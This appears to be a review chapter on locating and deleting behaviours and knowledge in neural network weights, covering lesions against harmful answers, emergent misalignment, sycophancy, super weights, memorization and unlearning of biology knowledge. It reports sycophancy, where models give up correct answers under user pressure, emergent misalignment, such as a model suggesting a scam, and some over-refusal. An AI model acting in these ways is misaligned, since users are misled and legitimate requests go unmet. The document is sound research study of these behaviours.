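| Llama, 8B | Base | 47.5% | – |
| Llama, 8B | Aligned | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen, 14B | Base | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen, 14B | Aligned | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | Base | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral, 7B | Instructions, no explicit safety training | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo, 7B | Base | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo, 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
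| OLMo, 7B | Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The OLMo results are the most useful, because they follow one model through its training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, disabling refusals cut the lesion's reduction in harmful answers from 82% to 39%, so much of the effect came from the model refusing more. After DPO, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, the lesion worked even with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first adds a refusal mechanism and later separates the weights for harmful answers from those for other tasks.

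The Qwen results fit less neatly, because the base model's harmful answers were already almost as separable as the aligned model's. Orgad and colleagues note that this base model refused or added warnings on 48% of the requests, perhaps because its original training text contained examples of such behaviour. But an intermediate OLMo checkpoint from before alignment training did so on 45%, and its harmful answers could be reduced by only 46.4%. A tendency to refuse is therefore not enough to predict separability. Each training stage also changes many things at once, and the researchers say that identifying the cause would take a controlled training experiment. Size seems to matter too. Among aligned Qwen models, they could not separate harmful answers in the 1.5-billion-weight model, and could do so in the 7-billion-weight model only with considerable side effects.

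### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give bad answers about others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one example, a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports suggested a scam when asked how to make money quickly. Orgad and colleagues tested whether this spread depends on a small set of weights.

They used 6,000 examples from each of three subjects: extreme sports, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They computed the B-TAP scores from these answers and deleted the selected weights from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the edited model on the same 5,000 examples and asked it open-ended questions. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent,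 misaligned and unrelated to the training subject.

Deleting the selected weights reduced emergent misalignment for every subject, while deleting matched random weights did not. Weights selected from one subject often worked for another. The edited models still learned the bad advice itself about as well as the unedited ones, even on the 1,000 prompts used to select the weights, so the deletion mainly limited how far the training generalised. It sometimes harmed other abilities too. Deleting the weights selected from extreme sports, for example, noticeably lowered the coding scores of the smaller Qwen model.

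The early version of the paper attributed emergent misalignment to weights shared by different kinds of harmful answers. If fine-tuning on one kind of harm changes weights that serve all kinds, the effect should spread to the others. The later version tested this by deleting the weights for harmful answers before the fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than deleting weights selected for that purpose. Harmful answers and emergent misalignment evidently depend on largely different weights, so the original explanation was probably wrong, although each behaviour does seem to involve weights shared across subjects.

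### Sycophancy and learning from reliable sources

A lesion can also show that two seemingly different behaviours are related. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply B-TAP to factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. They suspected that this behaviour is part of a generally useful ability to revise answers in response to new information.

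They used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion. For each, they collected 512 cases in which the model had given in after a user suggested a wrong answer or merely doubted the right one. The benign data included neutral questions from the same question sets. They then deleted 1,000 weights, or about one in ten million of those eligible.

On new questions with the same kinds of user comment, deleting the selected weights lowered the rate at which the Llama model gave in from 57.4% to 37.5%, and the Qwen model's rate from 51.3% to 29.4%. With matched random deletions, the rates were 57.4% and 50.8%. The effect carried over to a question set and forms of pressure not used to choose the weights, such as objecting after the model had answered. Instructing the Llama model to avoid being overly agreeable lowered its rate more, to 21.8%, but also cut its accuracy on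 MMLU from 57.0% to 35.9%. After the deletion, its MMLU accuracy was 57.7%.

The 1,000 weights would look like sycophancy weights from these results alone. Shapira and colleagues then attributed the same kinds of claim to reliable sources, such as experts and textbooks. They measured, in log-odds, how far a claim moved the model toward the answer it supported. A shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 by about 17.

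| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User suggests the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The lesion weakened every kind of updating. In the Llama model, it reduced the effect of correct information from reliable sources by 53%, but reduced the effect of wrong suggestions from users, one of the effects it was meant to prevent, by only 35%. The results were somewhat better in the Qwen model, where the reductions were 25% for correct information and 42% for wrong suggestions. The lesion probably did not damage the use of prompts in general, because both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples,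 though this test had only 100 questions for each of two tasks.

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 38.8% in the Llama model and 30.2% in the Qwen model were also in the sycophancy set. Rerunning the sycophancy selection on different examples reproduced only 84.7% and 69.9% of its weights, so even if the two behaviours used the same weights, the overlap would probably be below 100%. A selection based on trivia questions shared only about 1% of its weights with the sycophancy set. Some of the overlap between the two behaviours may come from the format, since both involve multiple-choice questions with an added claim and the trivia questions do not. But the benign data included multiple-choice questions without claims, which should have protected weights that only process the multiple-choice format.

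Commercial models show a similar link without any lesion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. The model that resisted users better also accepted good information much less often. However, the lesion had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on agreement with their moral views, which people also call sycophancy.

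### Super weights and the microprocessor

Even when deleting a few weights removes a behaviour, those weights may not specialize in it. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. The deletion raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduced its accuracy on standard questions to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where several of the researchers worked, deleting thousands of other unusually large weights does only slight damage, even if some are larger than this "super weight".

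The later paper *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that deleting super weights was catastrophic in all five models for which it used the published positions. In the two models where it also deleted the largest weights, doing so had little effect, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

Deleting a super weight leaves a model unable to write a sensible sentence about any subject. Researchers who tested only whether the model could still write malware might conclude that they had found the weight for malware. Testing anything else would expose the mistake. B-TAP's protected set should exclude such a weight, but its first-order score describes small changes and could miss a weight whose deletion is disastrous. Testing the edited model is the better safeguard. After the lesion for harmful answers, perplexity rose only from 6.8 to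 7.1 in the Llama model and from 5.2 to 5.6 in the smaller Qwen model, so the deletion had not removed a super weight.

Jonas and Kording's microprocessor is a harder case, because deleting some of its transistors stopped only one game. If deleting one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and deleting another stopped only Pitfall, the two results would form a double dissociation, although neither transistor is specific to a game.

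The B-TAP studies include controls for several simpler objections. Comparisons with matched random deletions show that the choice of weights matters, and tests of other abilities rule out a general collapse. Tests that bypass refusals show that the models were not just refusing more often. The effect also transferred to new requests and other kinds of harm, which is broader evidence than the microprocessor experiment provided, since that covered only three games.

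None of these controls shows what the deleted weights compute. The weights may serve a general function that harmful answers depend on more than most benchmark tasks do, and the refused questions about personal finance suggest that this function extends beyond harmful answers. In the sycophancy study, the benchmarks did not show that the lesion had weakened the use of reliable information. Shapira and colleagues found the broader function by testing a specific hypothesis about what else the weights might do.

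## What the weights show about memorized and shared knowledge

A lesion starts from one target behaviour, so it reveals little about how the rest of the network is organized. Other studies measure that organization across many examples at once, and they bear on four possible descriptions of how knowledge is stored. It may be separate, in weights that little else uses; scattered over many layers; redundant, so that the model could still produce it after losing part of the network; or shared, so that recalling it takes weights that also serve other purposes. More than one description can apply. For example, a memory that depends on a few specialized weights in every layer is both separate and scattered.

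### Wrong labels as a test of memorization

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the earlier view that image classifiers memorize unusual examples in their last few layers. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels. Nothing in a picture of a frog suggests the label "truck", so a network that gives this answer must have memorized it.

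In one experiment, researchers reset a single layer to its random starting values, froze the others and retrained the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorized, although the layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must have held enough information to produce these labels, so the memories were redundant at the level of whole layers.

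Maini and colleagues next deleted neurons one at a time. At each step, they chose the neuron with the largest gradient for one image relative to the rest of the data, and they stopped when the network's prediction for that image changed. This took 5.1 deletions on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons came from many layers, and the deletions for mislabelled images did less damage to predictions for other images. This supports the view that memories are scattered across the network and fairly separate from one another. Mislabelled images could also need fewer deletions because the network learned their labels against the evidence of similar images, which would make those labels easier to disrupt.

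Deleting five neurons destroys a memory that survives the rebuilding of an entire layer. Deletion leaves a gap in the computation, while retraining fills the gap with a layer that can pass on signals from the other layers. This is probably why the wrong labels came back after retraining.

### Why shared directions are steep on average

Language models memorize thousands of passages, and searching for the neurons behind each one is slow. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues instead looked for parts of the weights that models tend to use for memorized text in general, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They worked with directions, which are combinations of changes to many weights. In the two-weight model, for example, the loss is curved if both weights rise together and flat if one rises as the other falls. Diagonal scores don't capture this difference.

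The full Fisher matrix captures such differences, but for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs it would have a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces it with two smaller matrices. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is $g_i a_j$, where $a_j$ is the incoming activation and $g_i$ is the gradient at the output. The Fisher entry for two weights is therefore an average of four factors, which K-FAC splits into two averages:

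$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\, g_k a_l]\approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

This approximation would be exact if activations and gradients varied independently. The averages $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]$ form a matrix $G$ and the averages $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]$ form a matrix $A$, each with a million entries in this example. The eigenvectors of each matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how strongly the data extend along it. Pairing an eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ with an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ gives a direction in the weights, and its estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues, $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

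Merullo and colleagues computed these matrices from about 20 million tokens of text, drawing the labels from the model's own predictions, as the true Fisher requires. They expected memorized text to use the flat directions. This seems to contradict earlier research, which found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights makes the model forget that example.

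Averaging explains the reversal. Suppose that 1,000 examples all use one direction, each with a curvature of 1, so the average curvature is 1. A single memorized example uses another direction, with a curvature of 100, and the other 999 don't use it. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.1, so it looks ten times flatter than the shared direction. Other memorized examples use their own directions, so their curvatures don't add up in any one direction.

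The measurements fit this account, but the separation is a matter of degree, since flat and steep directions both responded to memorized text and to other text. At the input to layer 22 of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

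### Removing the flat directions

The edit writes a weight matrix $W$ in terms of these directions, with a coefficient $C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$ for each pair. It keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the other coefficients to zero. If four pairs had curvatures of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, a share of 60% would keep the first two. Merullo and colleagues used a share of 60% to edit two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo model.

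Unlike SSD, this edit needs only general text and no forget set. It removes whatever the model hardly uses when processing that text. It is closer to Optimal Brain Damage but ignores the size of the coefficients, so it can delete large ones where the average curvature is low.

The comparison method, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask that deletes individual weights to raise the loss on 500 memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. A third edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by how much they contribute to the matrix itself, without using any data. For each model, the table shows how many new passages from the training data and how many famous historical quotations it still reproduced exactly, along with its perplexity on ordinary text.

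| Method | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet learned to suppress text like its training passages but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both kinds, though it was never trained on memorized text. It still needed memorized passages, which Merullo and colleagues used to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

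The SVD edit did about as well, so this result alone is weak evidence for curvature in particular. The curvature edit had a clearer lead in two other tests. In an OLMo model with 1 billion weights, 27.7% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit, at a similar perplexity. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, both edits cut the share of memorized labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the flat directions in that network had, on balance, been lowering its accuracy.

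### Arithmetic and rare facts went too

Flat directions in a language model hold more than memorized passages. The next table shows how much of the 7-billion-weight model's original performance remained after the curvature edit.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
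| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one school math problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but then answered 220 instead of 260. The edit lowered accuracy on such problems from 67.5% to 44.7%, but raised accuracy on evaluating expressions like "not true and false" from 76.4% to 81.2%.

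BalancedSubnet did much less damage here than the curvature edit. It left accuracy at 61.0% on the school problems and 76.6% on a set of trivia questions, where the original model scored 78.0% and the curvature-edited model 64.8%. The curvature edit suppresses even memorized text that nobody identified beforehand, but it also suppresses useful knowledge.

The damage to facts depended on how common they were. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, fell by a few points or not at all. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest relations, dropped by 78%. Frequently mentioned facts may rely on directions that many texts use, while rare facts may be stored more like memorized passages. Factual recall is thus partly separable from reasoning, but not from arithmetic. B-TAP could not remove factual recall without also impairing harmful answers.

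Merullo and colleagues can only speculate about why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may have a precise procedure that few texts use, and in either case the weights involved would look flat on average. They also warn that estimates for the flattest directions can be numerically unstable. They don't claim to have removed the memories, and they expect further training could bring them back.

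### Memorized text built from general abilities

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that memorized text has weights of its own. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost the same data. They also trained one copy repeatedly on a set of new passages until it had memorized much of them, and used the other as a control.

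The control also predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly, so these didn't require memorization. For the rest, Huang and colleagues transplanted activations from the copy that had memorized a passage into the control, one layer at a time. Some transplants made the control produce the next memorized token. For these, they tested whether the control's own attention or feed-forward component could produce the same result when it received only the transplanted input. In most layers, it could in more than half of the cases, although its weights had never learned the passage. In a few lower layers the share was only about 30%, so these layers probably held more of the information specific to the memorized passage.

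No single transplant recovered a passage. Transplants could produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. The experiment used a model with 160 million weights, and larger models may spread memorization across their weights differently.

Evidence on how easily models memorize text points to the same conclusion. Better-trained checkpoints memorized longer stretches of text, and they generally memorized natural passages better than the same tokens in random order. If models kept exact text in a separate store, there would be little reason for grammatical sentences to be easier to memorize.

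Sharing also helps explain why a model that has unlearned a text from one prompt can still reproduce it from others. Huang and colleagues made a small model unlearn 50-token continuations, then tried about a thousand variants of each prompt, some with a shifted starting point and some with a similar word swapped in. After gradient ascent, the model reproduced 19 tokens on average from the original prompt, but 35 from the shifted prompt that recovered the most. After neuron pruning, it reproduced 4 and 14, but it often repeated itself. In a similar test on the OLMo model after the curvature edit, the model reproduced 6.6 tokens from original prompts and 13.3 from shifted ones.

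These findings are compatible with the curvature results. Reciting a passage may depend on a small specialized contribution and a lot of ordinary language processing. Removing the specialized part stops the recitation, but the directions that contain it are also used for other processing, which would explain why the curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%.

How separately a model stores a memorized passage may depend on how often the passage appears in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training updates affected memorized passages at different stages of Pythia's training. For passages with more than five copies in the data, updates from other text tended to undo the memory, so repetition was needed to keep it. For memorized passages with at most five copies, updates from other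 text were roughly perpendicular to the memory and left it intact. Frequent passages seem to rely on weights that other text also changes, while rare passages that stay memorized seem to occupy their own directions. The study covers 32 passages of each kind and simulates the updates at saved checkpoints, so its account of training is approximate.

It also found that memorization involved the lower layers most, and that changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers, removed the memorization from the final model. In OLMo, the best edits were in layers 23 to 25, though the models and methods differ. Maini and colleagues had also found that the layers most critical for memorized labels changed with the network and the data, so there seems to be no single depth where networks store memories.

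### Locations that shift during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may change which weights a task depends on, so even a correct location can become outdated. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits during fine-tuning, defining a circuit as the set of weight matrices and connections that most affect the output on one task. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on a target task while trying to preserve performance on science questions, and searched for the circuit again at each step.

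Fine-tuning changed the circuits substantially, even for a task on which the model already scored over 85%. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving feed-forward layers. A circuit shows which connections influence the output, so a change in it doesn't prove that stored knowledge moved, and training may only have given the model another way to access that knowledge.

The drift matters for any method that picks weights first and trains them afterward. On arithmetic, Chen and colleagues trained either the 800 components of the original circuit or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices. The two selections performed about equally well, and both did better than training the whole model. But performance was clearly better when the researchers first fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, and then trained only those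 components in a fresh copy. This helps diagnose the problem but is not yet a practical method, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first. It suggests one reason why WAGLE and MemFlex did the same as or worse than random selection in Lee and colleagues' tests, since both choose their weights from the model as it was before unlearning.

Chen and colleagues argue that choosing what to train by location appears to work for unlearning facts because feed-forward circuits drift less. Their evidence for this is thin. Accuracy on WMDP biology questions fell to 26.4% when they trained the original circuit and 28.4% when they trained random components, and guessing would give 25%. When they targeted the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which relies mainly on attention, 4.5% remained after training the original circuit and 4.8% after training random components.

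### Training that keeps knowledge in one place

Researchers who control the training can avoid the search by deciding in advance where some knowledge will go. Maini and colleagues did this for their mislabelled images with a method called example-tied dropout. Some neurons are always active, and each image also has a few that are active only when the network trains on that image. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, deleting all the image-specific neurons cut the share of memorized wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%, but accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the training images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual, so it had apparently needed to memorize them.

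Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, extended the idea to whole subjects. The entire network processes every example, but a mask on the gradients lets selected data update only a chosen region. Deleting that region after training should then remove the network's knowledge of the subject.

Routing has an advantage over leaving the selected data out of training when nobody can label all of the relevant data. Labelled examples create useful features in the region. These features also help the model predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations, and that dimension also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

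Their largest test routed 20 words about viruses and genetics, such as "DNA" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on general text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tested recovery by retraining on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. The removal was selective after these steps, but most of the original effect was general damage.

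Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced that damage with selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. Articles that a classifier labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off to keep the rest of the model from depending on them, as it had in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment with repeated stories. The remaining articles updated all the weights.

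At any given level of general performance, the model knew less biology after the deletion than models trained on filtered data. One filter left out the biology articles, and a stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Many articles outside biology contain some biology, and the reserved weights seem to have absorbed part of it. Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology and counted the steps it needed to reach the original model's performance:

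| Method | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
| Training without biology and related articles | 350 |

The deletion may resist retraining partly because the model is slightly weaker. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, the gap to the weaker filter closed in the later stages of retraining. Even so, the deletion withstood retraining about as well as never training on the articles. In the earlier recovery tests, no edit to a finished model achieved this without severely damaging the model.

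The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. To measure how much knowledge escaped the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained another model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The rest of the network learned as much from about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Those models are tiny by current standards. All the results are losses on text because the models were too small for tests like WMDP.

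### A removable part for every article

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each article a combination of neurons, because reserving weights for each subject doesn't work when any of six million articles might have to be removed. Each feed-forward layer of their 1-billion-weight model has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random number generator uses an article's title to select 100 sinks, which are the only sinks active when the model trains on that article.

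The model separates facts unique to an article from shared ones without being given labels, because updates from other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons but disturb an article's sinks much less. The sinks therefore learn an unusual fact first. Once they predict it well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it, and any trace of it there fades. A fact that appears in many articles stays in the shared neurons because those articles keep reinforcing it.

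To unlearn an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sinks and activated those of the most similar article. The model lost facts found only in the deleted article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without that article. Both models also kept some facts that can be inferred from related articles. NPO and gradient ascent damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the unique ones.

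In a second model, the researchers treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the sinks for the books switched off, the model relearned them about as quickly as a model that had never seen them. Further training reversed the unlearning from NPO within 10 steps. On four standard language tests, a model with sinks averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model averaged 55.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

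Only the combination of sinks is specific to an article. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and two articles share 1.25 of their 100 sinks on average. Switching sinks off leaves the weights intact, so anyone who has the model and the article's title can switch them on again. Permanently setting an article's sinks to zero would prevent this, but it would also remove a few neurons from many other articles, and 80 such deletions would remove about 63% of the pool. Using what the sinks hold also requires knowing which article a question is about.

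The sources must be fixed before training, and their labels must be reliable. In the earlier work on memorization sinks, Ghosal and colleagues found that isolation weakened when half of the repetitions of a passage had inconsistent labels. It is also unknown whether the isolation would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Surviving that training may be the hardest condition to meet, since circuits in ordinary models shift during fine-tuning.
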